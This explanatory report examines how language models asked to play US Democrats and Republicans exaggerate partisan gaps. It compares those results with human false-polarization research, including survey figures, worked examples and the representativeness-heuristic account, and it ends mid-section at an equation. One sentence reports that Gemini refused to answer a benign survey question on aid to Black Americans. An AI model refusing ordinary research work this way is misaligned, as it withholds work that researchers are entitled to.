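# Exaggerated ideological extremity in language-model portrayals of partisans

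## What it means for a simulated partisan to be too extreme

A simulated partisan is a language model told to answer or act as a member or supporter of a party or ideology. Researchers use simulated partisans to fill in surveys, populate artificial social networks and argue the other side of a political conversation. In several studies, simulated partisans are further apart in their views, or agree more with their own side, than the people they portray. For example, Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) compares an April 2026 survey of adults in the United States with a simulated version of it. In the real survey, 69% of Republicans and Republican-leaning adults approved of the way Donald Trump was doing his job, compared with 88% in the simulated one. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, the figures were 5% and 8%. The gap between the parties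 was therefore 64 points in the real survey and 80 points in the simulated one.

People tend to believe that opposing partisans are further apart than they are, a similar mistake known as false polarization. Some simulations instead make partisans too moderate. Most of the evidence on these errors is from the United States, so "partisan" in this report nearly always means a Democrat or a Republican.

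### How researchers make a simulated partisan

To simulate survey respondents, a researcher writes a persona prompt (the text that tells the model whom to portray), adds a question with its answer options, and records the model's answer. Repeating this for many personas produces a sample of synthetic respondents. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee et al. (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, adopt personas with certain demographic and political characteristics and answer a series of questions about feelings towards social and political groups.

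Researchers make some consequential choices when they write a persona prompt, before the model answers anything. These prompts vary greatly in length, and the shortest is just a party label. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) prints a longer one, written from survey answers. It describes a married 32-year-old woman from California with a graduate degree and a high income, who voted for Joe Biden in 2020, is a strong Democrat and considers herself slightly liberal. It also lists the groups she loves and hates. A group went on the love list if the respondent rated it 90 or more out of 100, and on the hate list if the rating was 10 or less. Ratings of 91 and 100 therefore both become "love", and a group rated 60 appears on neither list.

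A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's recorded data, and its answers are compared with that person's. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes one project that used interview transcripts from more than 1,000 people and another that used more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each.

Whatever the prompt, a simulated Republican who answers 6 on a seven-point scale is too extreme only if most of the Republicans she is supposed to resemble answer lower. The usual benchmark for human answers is a good survey. For American politics, that is often the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters that has covered presidential elections since 1948. American National Election Studies' *ANES 2024 Time Series Study Full Release* (2026) contains 5,521 interviews with adult citizens, conducted between August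 and Election Day. Staff then tried to reach the same people again after the vote. Each person answers many questions about policy, parties and candidates, so researchers can see how an individual's opinions relate to one another as well as what each party's supporters think on average.

Research on simulated partisans often uses two kinds of survey question. The first is a seven-point issue scale, on which respondents place themselves between two opposed positions. For health insurance, 1 stands for a government plan, 7 for a private one, and 4 is the middle. People without a view can say that they haven't thought much about it. The scales don't all run from left to right. On government spending, 1 means many fewer services and 7 means many more, so anyone averaging across issues has to reverse some of the scales first. The second kind of question asks for general ideology, in seven steps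 from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

The other instrument is the feeling thermometer, which asks for warmth towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the wording of the American National Election Studies' *2024 Household Questionnaire* (2024), ratings between 50 and 100 degrees mean that the respondent feels favourable and warm. Subtracting the rating of the other party from the rating of one's own gives the thermometer gap:

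thermometer gap = warmth towards own party − warmth towards the other party

Someone who rates her own party at 80 degrees on a feeling thermometer and the other party at 30 has a gap of 50. This gap measures affective polarization, which is how much more she likes her own party than the other, rather than disagreement on policy. A person can choose the midpoint of every issue scale and still rate the other party at 5 degrees. Exaggerated thermometer ratings in simulated partisans therefore don't imply exaggerated positions on health insurance, so researchers have to check each separately.

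### Four errors that look alike

"Too extreme" can mean at least four things, and they need different data to detect.

Most literally, simulated partisans are too extreme when their positions are farther from the middle of the scale than those of real partisans. Measuring this requires individual answers from both humans and simulations, on a scale that has a middle. Party averages can be badly misleading, because a party with half its supporters at 1 and half at 7 on a seven-point scale has an average of 4, which looks perfectly moderate.

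A simulation can also exaggerate the partisan gap, which is the difference between the average positions of the two parties' supporters on one question. Checking this takes only four numbers, the human and simulated averages for each party, and published tables often include them. The gap can be far too wide even when no simulated partisan is near the ends of the scale. If real Democrats average 3.8 and real Republicans 4.2, a simulation with averages of 3 and 5 makes the gap five times too large, even though its partisans are quite moderate.

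Simulated partisans can also show too little within-party diversity, meaning that supporters of one party differ from one another less than real supporters do. To detect this, a researcher needs the full spread of answers within each party and many distinct personas. Sending the same one-line prompt twenty times may well produce some variation, but that variation reflects randomness in how the model generates text, not how Democrats differ from one another. Digital twins are better suited to measuring this diversity. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that every twin has its own complete set of answers, that two twins with very similar profiles can answer differently, and that researchers can look up which subgroups the model consistently gets wrong.

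Too much ideological consistency is the hardest to spot. Ideological consistency is how well a person's position on one issue predicts that person's positions on others, so detecting an excess of it takes at least two questions put to the same respondents. No study of a single question can find it, however large the sample. There is a fairly mundane way in which it could arise, too. Michailidis and colleagues posed each question separately and entered the full persona prompt anew each time. With that procedure, words like "strong Democrat" bear afresh on every single answer, whereas a real strong Democrat may have opinions on defence spending that owe very little to her party. (That is a plausible mechanism; the procedure alone doesn't prove it.)

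The approval figures from April 2026 aren't enough to distinguish all of these errors. When a question records only whether people approve, the percentage who approve determines both the average and the spread of the answers. Raising approval among Republicans from 69% to 88% moves the parties further apart, but it also reduces the share of Republicans who did not approve from 31% to 12%. On a seven-point scale, the errors can occur separately, as an example with ten invented people shows.

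### Ten people on one scale

Say five Democrats stand at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the health insurance scale, and five Republicans at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The Democrats average 3 and the Republicans 5. Simulation A puts every Democrat at 1 or 2 and every Republican at 6 or 7. Simulation B puts every Democrat at 3 and every Republican at 5.

The standard deviation in the table measures spread, or roughly how far a typical supporter stands from the party's average. The overlap is the share of supporters that both parties have in common at each point on the scale, added up across all the points. The real parties each have a fifth of their supporters at 3, a fifth at 4 and a fifth at 5, so they overlap by 60%.

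| | Democrats | Republicans | Average distance from 4 | Raw gap | Standard deviation within each party | Gap divided by standard deviation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.4 | 60% |
| Simulation A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.49 | 10.6 | 0% |
| Simulation B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

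Simulation A fails on every measure. Simulation B matches the real averages and raw gap exactly, so a researcher who checked nothing else would pass it. It is even less extreme than reality in the literal sense, since its people stand 1 point from the middle on average and the real ones stand 1.4. But no Democrat in it agrees with any Republican. The ten real people form 25 Democrat-Republican pairs. The two agree in three of those pairs, and the Democrat stands to the right of the Republican in another three. In both simulations, the Republican is further right in all 25.

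Dividing the gap between the parties by the standard deviation within them flags both simulations, but it mixes two errors. In Simulation A the result rises from 1.4 to 10.6, partly because the gap has grown to 2.6 times its real size and partly because the spread has shrunk to about a third. In Simulation B, members of the same party don't differ at all, so the result isn't finite. One fix is to divide the simulated gap by the *human* standard deviation. Simulation A then scores 3.7, and Simulation B scores 1.4, the same as the real people. This measures only the gap, so the loss of diversity has to be checked separately.

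Overlap also detects both, but it can't fall below zero, so once the parties have separated completely, it can't distinguish a simulation that puts them two points apart from one that puts them at opposite ends of the scale.

The choice of measure changes the picture for real voters too. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, give averages and standard deviations for Democrats and Republicans in ANES data. The raw gap is 1.8 points on health insurance and 1.65 on general ideology, so health insurance seems to divide the parties slightly more. But people within each party differ a lot over health insurance and much less over whether to call themselves liberal or conservative. Divided by the standard deviation, the gaps come to about 0.95 and 1.3, and the order reverses. (The data pool many survey years, so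 they are a poor guide to how far apart the parties are today.)

Something like Simulation B happens in practice. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) compared real and synthetic answers on how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump. Among synthetic respondents, 92% chose one of the two middle options, "fairly well" or "not too well", compared with 43% of real adults. Only 3% of synthetic respondents chose "not at all well", compared with 40% of real adults. These figures cover all adults rather than one party, but they show that the simulated answers rarely fall at the ends of the scale and so miss most of the real disagreement.

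Measuring ideological consistency requires answers to at least two questions. Suppose five Democrats answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on health insurance and, in the same order, 4, 1, 3, 5 and 2 on defence spending. The correlation between the two sets of answers is zero, so knowing a Democrat's view on one issue doesn't help in guessing her view on the other. Now suppose a simulation produces the same five answers to each question but gives each person the same number on both. The correlation is then 1. The simulation would match the real Democrats on every measure in the table for both questions, but its Democrats would be more ideologically consistent than the real ones.

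This correlation should be calculated within one party, because a researcher who pools the parties can mistake a wide gap between them, or a lack of diversity within them, for ideological consistency. If the five Republicans follow the real Democrats' pattern two points higher on both scales, the correlation is zero within each party but 0.33 across all ten people, because the parties have different averages. If Simulation B placed all members of each party at the same point on each question, the correlation across all ten would be 1, because nobody would differ from their party's average.

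### A model's own leaning

A language model's own political leaning, if it has one, is separate from how it portrays other people. Researchers measure the leaning by asking the model for its views without giving it a persona. Jeoung and colleagues cite earlier work that found a left-leaning orientation or a pro-environmental stance this way. To measure the portrayal, researchers give the model a persona and compare its answers with those of real people who fit it. A model could lean left and still portray Republicans accurately, and a neutral model could caricature both parties.

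The two problems can occur together. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, a summary of research on digital twins, lists them as separate distortions. The twins tended to answer as an average member of a group instead of as an individual, and they also had ideological biases, such as being more optimistic about technology than the people they modeled.

If a model's political leaning affects its personas, it should shift both parties in the same direction, whereas exaggeration widens the gap between them. Suppose the true party averages are 3 and 5 on a scale where lower numbers are further left. Simulated averages of 2.5 and 4.5 mean that both parties have shifted half a point to the left while the gap is still 2. Simulated averages of 2.5 and 5.5 mean no overall shift and a gap of 3. The average of the two parties' errors therefore gives the overall shift,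 and the difference between the errors gives the widening.

Simulated approval of Trump in April 2026 was 19 points too high among Republicans and 3 points too high among Democrats. On average, the answers drifted 11 points towards approving of him, and the gap between the parties was 16 points too wide. A left-leaning model whose opinions influenced its answers should have drifted the other way, so the model's leaning is a poor explanation here. Out-of-date information is a likelier explanation for at least part of the error, since approval among real Republicans had fallen from 84% at the start of 2025.

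## How people misjudge the distance between the parties

People exaggerated the views of partisans long before language models were asked to portray them. Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues (2015), in *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States*, trace the research back to the Vietnam War, when students at the University of Oregon guessed the attitudes of pro-war "hawks" and anti-war "doves" and overestimated the distance between them. Fernbach and Van Boven (2021) point out in *False polarization* that the name "false polarization" for this overestimate is slightly misleading, because Democrats and Republicans do disagree, though less than people think.

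### Student partisans and naive realism

Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995), in *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, attributed the exaggeration to naive realism. A naive realist believes that she sees the world as it is and that any reasonable person would see it the same way. When other people disagree, she assumes that something is distorting their view, most likely ideology. She therefore expects everyone else's beliefs to follow their politics much more closely than her own do, and so imagines the two camps as far apart.

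In 1989, researchers recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life members of campus groups at Stanford University. Participants read about six women who had decided to have an abortion, for reasons that ranged from rape to career plans. They rated their sympathy for each woman and then guessed how typical students on both sides would rate it. Pro-choice participants were more sympathetic by 2.0 points on average, but they had expected a difference of 3.3 points, and pro-life participants had expected 3.7. Both sides underestimated how sympathetic the pro-life students were and overestimated how sympathetic the pro-choice students were.

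The exaggeration didn't appear on every question. In a follow-up, students in a psychology class predicted how their classmates would judge the effects of restricting abortion. The two sides disagreed slightly more than either had predicted on two questions: whether people would use more birth control, and whether families would adopt most of the unwanted babies.

Robinson and colleagues' other experiment used a real case, the 1986 death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man hit by a car as he fled a group of white pursuers in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. Stanford undergraduates (23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 who placed themselves in the middle) read the same one-page summary and judged whether a series of statements about the case were true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0, most hostile to Griffith, to 100, most hostile to his pursuers. Liberals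 averaged 63.2 and conservatives 54.2, a gap of about 9 points. Liberals and conservatives both guessed that the gap would be about 36 points, and those in the middle guessed 41. All three groups expected the average conservative to be more lenient towards the pursuers than any of the 20 conservatives actually was.

Hostility towards the other side doesn't explain these guesses well, since students on neither side made the biggest mistake. Partisans also misjudged their own side. Conservatives guessed that their fellow conservatives would average 36.8, which was more than 17 points too low. Robinson and colleagues concluded that everyone shared an exaggerated idea of how partisanship affects people's judgment. But participants thought they had been less influenced by ideology than other people, including their own allies.

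These findings come from small groups of students on a mostly liberal campus, where the conservatives may have been unusual. Robinson and colleagues also worried that people asked about a "typical" partisan might picture an especially clear example rather than an average member. They tried to prevent this in the Howard Beach experiment by defining each group as the participants who had ticked one of the two outermost points at its end of a liberal-conservative scale, and by asking for the group's mean answer. Participants still guessed a gap about four times too wide.

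### National surveys

Political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra asked 510 randomly selected people across the United States to place themselves and typical members of each party on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* reports that Democrats placed themselves at about 3.4 and Republicans at about 4.5, while respondents placed typical Democrats at 2.9 and typical Republicans at 5.1. The perceived gap was 2.2 points, twice the real gap of 1.1. Most of the error concerned the other party. Democrats placed typical Republicans almost a full point too far to the right but were only slightly wrong about fellow Democrats, and Republicans made the same mistake in reverse.

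Westfall and colleagues used far more data, with over 20,000 responses to the American National Election Studies from several decades up to 2008. On ten issues, from defence spending to the role of women, respondents placed themselves, "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party" on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured the perceived gap as the distance between the two party placements, and the real gap as the distance between the average positions of people who called themselves Democrats and those who called themselves Republicans. Respondents overestimated the gap on every issue, often by a factor of two. Both gaps grew over the decades, but the difference between them stayed roughly constant.

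The factor of two needs some care because it compares effect sizes, which are gaps divided by a standard deviation. For the perceived gap, the standard deviation presumably measures how much respondents' guesses varied. Guesses about where a party stands can vary less than its supporters' own positions, and that alone would make the perceived effect size larger. The raw perceived gaps were also too wide, however. Westfall and colleagues excluded the 4.9% of respondents who mostly had the parties the wrong way round, which is reasonable but makes the average perceived gap a little wider.

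People saw the parties as further apart if they identified strongly with a party or held extreme opinions, and especially if their extreme opinions matched their party's side. Partisans also exaggerated the opposing party's position more than their own party's. Because some people might tend to choose the ends of rating scales, Westfall and colleagues compared each respondent's answers across issues. Respondents perceived a wider gap on the issues where their own views were more extreme, which a general tendency to give extreme answers can't explain.

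Independents saw the parties as closer together than partisans did. This is somewhat at odds with the Howard Beach result, where neutral students guessed the widest gap of all. Neutral Stanford undergraduates probably follow politics more closely than the average independent voter, which may explain the difference, but neither study tested this. In both studies, people who weren't committed partisans also exaggerated the gap, including moderates with the weakest party ties in the national data.

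More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, surveyed 2,100 Americans with the polling company YouGov for *The Perception Gap*, asking what share of the other side held certain views. Democrats and Republicans thought almost twice as many of their opponents held views they considered extreme as actually did. The most ideological groups in both parties were the least accurate, and politically disengaged people were three times as accurate as those groups. People who read the news "most of the time" were almost three times as far off as those who read it "only now and then". More education went with larger errors among Democrats but not among Republicans.

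These are correlations, and More in Common does not claim that reading the news causes the mistake. Critics attacked the survey's methods soon after it came out. In *The Perception Gap*, a commentary for the academic group Heterodox Academy, Stevens (2019) replied that each study has weaknesses, but that student samples, online samples and national probability samples all show an error in the same direction. That is a fair defence of the error's direction but is less persuasive about its size, which ranges from about twofold in the national studies to fourfold at Stanford and depends on the issue and the scale.

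### Whether "the party" means its politicians

A serious objection to the national election data is that a respondent thinking about "the Republican Party" may picture senators and presidential candidates rather than the people who vote for them. Politicians may be further apart than voters. If so, a wide estimate could be correct for politicians, even though the researchers meant to ask about voters.

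Westfall and colleagues tested this with 270 online participants, who judged six of the issues. Each participant saw one of four wordings. The average perceived gap was:

| Whom participants placed on the scale | Perceived gap in points |
|---|---|
| The Democratic and Republican parties | 1.86 |
| People who identify as Democrats or Republicans | 1.74 |
| People who identify as strong Democrats or Republicans | 2.12 |
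| Party members who hold elected office at any level | 1.46 |

If "the party" made people think of politicians, whom they saw as more extreme, the first wording should have produced a clearly wider gap than the second. The difference was 0.12 points and not statistically significant. With fewer than 70 people per wording on average, the test could have missed a small effect, but a small effect wouldn't explain a twofold error. The low figure for officeholders is more surprising, though participants may have been thinking of town councillors, since the wording covered every level of government. Nobody in the experiment judged members of Congress separately.

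Levendusky and Malhotra avoided confusion between voters and politicians by asking about ordinary supporters. The perceived gap between the parties was still twice the real one, so this confusion can't be the main cause of false polarization.

*(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, by Druckman, Klar and colleagues, argues that the words "Democrats" and "Republican Party" bring to mind stereotypes of politically engaged ideologues. Such people exist, but they aren't typical of either party's voters. These stereotypes matter for feelings as well as for policy estimates. Someone who gives the other party 10 degrees on a feeling thermometer may be rating an imagined activist, and the paper argues that partisans' dislike of the other party comes partly from this mistake.

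### Categories, simple stories and anger

Fernbach and Van Boven propose three processes behind false polarization, the most basic of which is categorical thinking. When people sort things into categories, they exaggerate the differences between categories and underestimate the differences within them. A map that colours American states red or blue makes the states look more politically divided than a map in shades of purple. The labels "Democrat" and "Republican" similarly make two overlapping groups look separate, and anyone asked about a typical member is likely to think of the clearest example of the category.

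The Monkey Cage's *Polarization in your head* (2016) reprints an example from research by Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood. On average, Americans thought that 32% of Democratic supporters were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the real figure was 6%. They also thought that 38% of Republican supporters earned over $250,000 a year, when 2% did. These guesses fit the representativeness heuristic, which means judging a group by the traits that most distinguish it from another group, even when few members have them. Robinson and colleagues had already mentioned this heuristic as a possible contributor to their results.

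People also oversimplify both the reasons for one another's opinions and the policies themselves. A voter may oppose a policy because of her values, because party leaders oppose it, or because she doesn't understand it well, but her opponents tend to attribute the disagreement entirely to values or ignorance. When people treat a policy as a matter of sacred principle rather than of costs and benefits, they see only a right side and a wrong side, with no room for partial agreement, so the two camps seem further apart than they are.

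Anger can make partisans see the parties as further apart. In one experiment that Fernbach and Van Boven review, researchers made Democrats and Republicans feel either angry or sad about Hurricane Katrina and a mass shooting. The angry participants' own opinions on how to respond became more polarized, and they perceived an even larger divide among other partisans. The sad participants' opinions were less polarized, and they perceived a smaller divide.

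The same review covers false meta-perceptions, which are mistaken beliefs about what the other side thinks of us. A Republican's guess about how warmly Democrats feel towards Republicans is a meta-perception, while her guess about their views on gun control is an ordinary perception. People on both sides overestimate how negatively their opponents feel about them, and more ideologically extreme people tend to overestimate it more. Someone who thinks her opponents despise her has less reason to play fair with them, and people who make this mistake also tend to want more distance from the other party and to support policies that break democratic norms for their own party's benefit.

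### Twenty Democrats and twenty Republicans

If people think about the parties categorically, they should place them too far apart and think each party is more uniform than it is. A single guess about the average Republican does not measure the second mistake. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, designed a task to measure both.

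In five studies, 9,405 American adults gave their own position on abortion, border control or gun control, using a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Most then received 20 tokens, each representing one Democrat, and 20 more representing Republicans or, in some studies, tokens for the other party only. They placed each token where they thought that person would stand. The average position of a party's tokens shows how extreme a participant thinks the party is, and the standard deviation shows how diverse the participant thinks it is.

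Dias and colleagues checked that people understood the task by asking some of them about baseball and colours. Participants put nearly all die-hard Red Sox fans at one end of a scale comparing the two teams' skill and nearly all die-hard Yankees fans at the other, but they gave a wide spread for Americans' preferences between blue and pink. People who were better with numbers were no more accurate about the diversity within the parties, so poor numeracy doesn't explain the results either.

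The main comparison with reality comes from Study 1, whose 2,069 participants matched the adult population on age, gender, education, region and race. In the table, a positive error in extremity means participants overestimated how extreme the party was, and a negative error in the standard deviation means they overestimated how uniform it was.

| Who judged whom | Error in average extremity | Error in standard deviation |
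|---|---|---|
| Democrats judging Republicans | −0.07 | −1.46 |
| Democrats judging Democrats | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Republicans judging Democrats | 0.02 | −1.59 |
| Republicans judging Republicans | 0.24 | −1.55 |

People underestimated the diversity within each party by more than a factor of two, and almost as much for their own party as for the other. Their estimates of how extreme the average partisan was were, on average, close to correct. Only Republicans' average error about fellow Republicans was statistically significant, at about a quarter of a point on an 11-point scale. Individuals still misjudged the average partisan, but roughly as many made her too extreme as too moderate.

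This challenges the older research, because people usually think of the parties as far apart on these three issues. Dias and colleagues suspected that the format of the question made the difference. In Study 2, they randomly assigned some participants to place tokens and others to give a single number for where most members of each party stood. Participants who gave single numbers put the parties 5.7 to 6.4 points apart, while those who placed tokens put them 4.8 to 5.2 points apart. The real gap on the three issues was 3.0 to 3.7 points.

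They suggest that when people think about Republicans, they remember extreme ones first. Suppose a participant first pictures someone at 9 on the scale. If she has to give one number, she may well answer 9. If she has 20 tokens to place, she might put eight at 9, then remember a colleague, an uncle and some neighbours, and put six at 8, four at 6 and two at 4. Her average is now 7.6, although her knowledge of Republicans hasn't changed. Participants' behaviour fits this account, as they tended to place extreme tokens first and more moderate ones later, whether they were depicting their own party or the other one.

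Dias and colleagues therefore think that single guesses mostly measure stereotypes rather than a considered view of the whole party. A persona prompt that gives only a party label looks much more like the single-number question than the tokens, because it asks for one answer from one unspecified Republican.

Another group in Study 2 learned that they could earn cash for placing tokens accurately. Survey respondents sometimes give answers that flatter their own side even when they know better, and a reward for accuracy should reduce this. The reward had no effect on the standard deviations, so people seem to have believed the parties were as uniform as they portrayed them. It did make the averages less extreme in some cases, by anything from almost nothing to 1.78 points, so some of the exaggerated extremity disappears when people have a reason to be careful.

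The claim that people don't exaggerate the average partisan is less certain than the finding about diversity. In Study 2, switching from a single number to tokens removed about one point of exaggeration, but one to two points remained. Those participants came from an online work platform, and 61% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 38% in Study 1. More educated Democrats made larger errors in More in Common's survey, so the sample may account for part of the difference between the studies. The Study 1 results also seem inconsistent. In their *Online Appendix*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024) combined all participants' tokens from that study into one "typical" distribution for each party and issue, and the two parties' averages are 5.0 to 5.8 points apart. If everyone placed 20 tokens per party, combining them shouldn't change the average, so these figures are hard to reconcile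 with the tiny errors in the table.

The evidence suggests that Americans badly underestimate how much members of the same party differ from one another. They also seem to exaggerate the distance between the parties, but by less than older studies suggested, and perhaps by very little in some samples. Participants who thought the other party was more extreme liked it less, and those who thought it was more diverse liked it more. The two associations were similar in strength after Dias and colleagues adjusted each for the other.

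### What happens when people learn the facts

If partisans dislike each other partly because of a factual mistake, correcting the mistake should help, and in several experiments it has. When Ahler and Sood told people what the other party's supporters were really like as a group, people saw those supporters as less extreme and felt less socially distant from them. When Druckman and colleagues described a typical supporter of the other party, who is much less ideological and politically engaged than people imagine, partisan animosity fell sharply, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a companion website to a set of political science textbooks.

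Accurate information about opponents can also change people's own positions. In an experiment that Fernbach and Van Boven describe, some participants learned where opposing partisans stood on issues such as a job guarantee and environmental protection, while others guessed. Those who learned the facts rated their own positions as less extreme than those who guessed. Guessing may explain part of this difference, because it could make people think about extreme opponents and give more extreme answers themselves.

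Correcting meta-perceptions has worked as well. Dias and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joseph Mernyk and others, which found that correcting Americans' false meta-perceptions reduced their support for partisan violence. But they also cite a 2023 study by Jan Voelkel and others, which found that interventions that reduce affective polarization do not necessarily reduce anti-democratic attitudes. A researcher who shows that a correction makes people like the other party more still has to test separately whether it makes them less willing to break democratic rules to oppose that party.

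Other methods rely less on statistics. People who read a complex text rather than a simple one before discussing abortion or euthanasia with an opponent were more convinced afterward that the two sides could compromise. In consensus conferences, opponents spend hours or days working with experts to try to reach agreement. This lets them see each other as individuals rather than as members of a category, but it takes a lot of money and time. Fernbach and Van Boven mention evidence that just hearing about the outcome of such a conference has some of the same benefits.

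Most corrections give people a more accurate average or percentage, but the largest error that Dias and colleagues measured was about how much views vary within a party. Someone who hears that the average Democrat stands at 3 doesn't learn that many stand at 5 or 6. Dias and colleagues suggest reminding people of the moderate and varied opponents they already know, or encouraging news organisations to portray each party's range of opinion more accurately, but they did not test either idea.

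## Language models asked where the parties stand

Jeoung and colleagues asked six language models to place the two parties on issue scales, a task taken from the American National Election Studies. Models and people answered nearly the same question, so their errors can be compared unusually directly by checking both against the positions of real partisans. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini Pro from Google, Llama2-70b and Llama3-8b from Meta, and Qwen2.5-72b from Alibaba. All six date from 2023 or 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger models.

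### How far apart the models put the parties

The ten questions covered general ideology, health insurance, jobs, government services, defence spending, aid to Black Americans, women's roles, urban unrest, the rights of people accused of crimes, and abortion. The abortion question had a four-point scale, and the others had seven-point scales. The researchers reversed two of the scales so that a higher number always meant a more Republican position. Each prompt described the scale and asked the model where it would place "Democrats" or "Republicans", and most of the models answered each prompt 20 times.

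Those 20 answers hardly varied. Llama2-70b gave the same number every time in 19 of the 20 combinations of party and question.

In an appendix, Jeoung and colleagues list the results by question for four of the six models. The figures below average those results over the questions. A negative error means the estimate is too far left, and a positive error means it is too far right.

| Who placed the parties | Error for Democrats | Error for Republicans | Gap between the parties |
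|---|---|---|---|
| Real partisans, placing themselves | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Survey respondents | −0.3 | +0.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama2-70b | −0.5 | +0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 | −1.3 | +0.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.9 | +1.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini (nine questions) | −1.2 | +1.3 | 3.5 |

Gemini refused to answer the question about aid to Black Americans, so its averages leave that question out.

People overestimated the gap between the parties by about 40%, while GPT-4's estimate was three times the actual gap. The human error is smaller than the factor of two that Westfall and colleagues found in the same surveys, probably because they compared effect sizes and excluded respondents who reversed the parties' positions. GPT-4 estimated a wider gap than people did on all ten questions, Gemini on all nine it answered, and GPT-3.5 on every question except abortion.

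Llama2-70b was less consistent. It put both parties at exactly 4 on the rights of the accused, where real partisans are half a point apart, and it understated the gap on government services. The paper reports that every model's gaps exceeded the real ones, which is true on average but not for these two questions.

A political leaning in the model explains little of this exaggeration. GPT-4's two errors average out to a leftward shift of about 0.2 points, but they widen the gap between the parties by 2.1 points. Randomness doesn't explain it either. Jeoung and colleagues ran GPT-4 at four settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are. At every setting, it put Democrats 1.4 to 1.5 points too far left and Republicans about half a point too far right.

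### Two problems with the benchmark

The survey file runs from 1948 to 2020, and the "real" positions pool answers from different decades. Someone who took the survey in 1980 was guessing about the parties of 1980. The prompts gave no date, so a model was presumably describing the parties as they had been more recently, after their supporters had moved further apart. This mismatch in dates may make the models, but not the human guessers, look more prone to exaggeration than they are.

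It's unlikely to be the whole explanation. The real gaps that Dias and colleagues recently measured on abortion, border control and gun control are equivalent to 1.8 to 2.2 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's average gap on the nine seven-point questions was 3.3, even though some of those questions concern much less divisive issues. Repeating the comparison with only the 2020 or 2024 survey would give a better estimate of the excess.

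The other problem, which also arises with people's guesses, is that we don't know whom the model has in mind. The survey asked people to place "the Democratic Party", while the prompts used "Democrats", and a model may have learned about both mostly from text about politicians. Changing the wording made little difference to people's guesses in Westfall and colleagues' experiment, but that result may not hold for models.

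### Traits that tell two groups apart

Jeoung and colleagues explain the exaggeration with the representativeness heuristic. They define how representative an answer *a* is of Republicans as a ratio:

representativeness of *a* = P(a | R) / P(a | D)

P(a | R) is the share of Republicans who give answer a, and P(a | D) is the share of Democrats who do. If 10% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats give an answer, the ratio P(a | R) / P(a | D) is 5, so the answer is highly representative of Republicans even though 90% of them give a different one.

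The definition comes from *Stereotypes*, by the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), which uses the example of the belief that people in Florida are old. Only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and far more are between 19 and 44. But Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of over-65s, so people think of them first and give them too much weight when estimating the average age.

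In one version of their model, a person who thinks about a group multiplies the true share of each type by its ratio, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose there are only three positions on an issue, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, and the parties are very similar:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Democrats | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.9 |
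| Real Republicans | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Ratio for Republicans | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | |
| Imagined Republicans | 12% | 46% | 42% | 2.29 |

The imagined Democrats mirror this, with an average of 1.71. The gap between the two averages is now 0.58, nearly three times the real gap of 0.2. The exaggeration builds on a real difference, since Republicans are in fact more often at position 3, though half of each party is actually in the middle. Bordalo and colleagues prove more generally that when the ratio rises steadily along the scale, this kind of weighting pushes the two averages apart in the correct directions.

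They also tested the idea on people, using pictures of 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in coloured T-shirts. In one condition, each group had 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the other, the boys' green shirts became blue, so that only girls wore green. Participants saw the pictures for 15 seconds and then said which colour was most common in each group. The comparison group affected what they remembered, with 46% wrongly choosing the rarer colour when only one group wore it, compared with 35% when both did.

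In the party data, the most representative answer is not always the most common one. On general ideology, "conservative" (6 on the scale) is the most representative answer for Republicans, with a ratio of 5.86, and also their most common, at 37%. On defence spending, their most representative answer is again 6, but their most common is 4. The heuristic should therefore cause larger errors on defence, and the errors are larger there for the four models that Jeoung and colleagues compare. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 0.9 points too far right on ideology and 2.0 on defence, and GPT-4's errors were 0.9 and 1.4.

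That is suggestive, but it's only two questions. Bordalo and colleagues could show that representativeness affects people's judgments because they changed the comparison group and kept the target group the same. Jeoung and colleagues always compared Republicans with Democrats. A closer test would ask a model about Republicans alongside another group, such as Libertarians, and check whether its answers about Republicans change. Without a test like that, their results show that models exaggerate real differences, but not that representativeness is the cause. For example, political writing may contain more committed partisans than the electorate does, which could produce the same pattern.

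### The kernel-of-truth equation

A stereotype has a kernel of truth if it exaggerates a difference that exists. Jeoung and colleagues take an equation for this from Bordalo and colleagues:

predicted R = (1 + γ) · actual R − γ · actual D

It is easier to read when rearranged:

predicted R = actual R + γ · (actual R − actual D)

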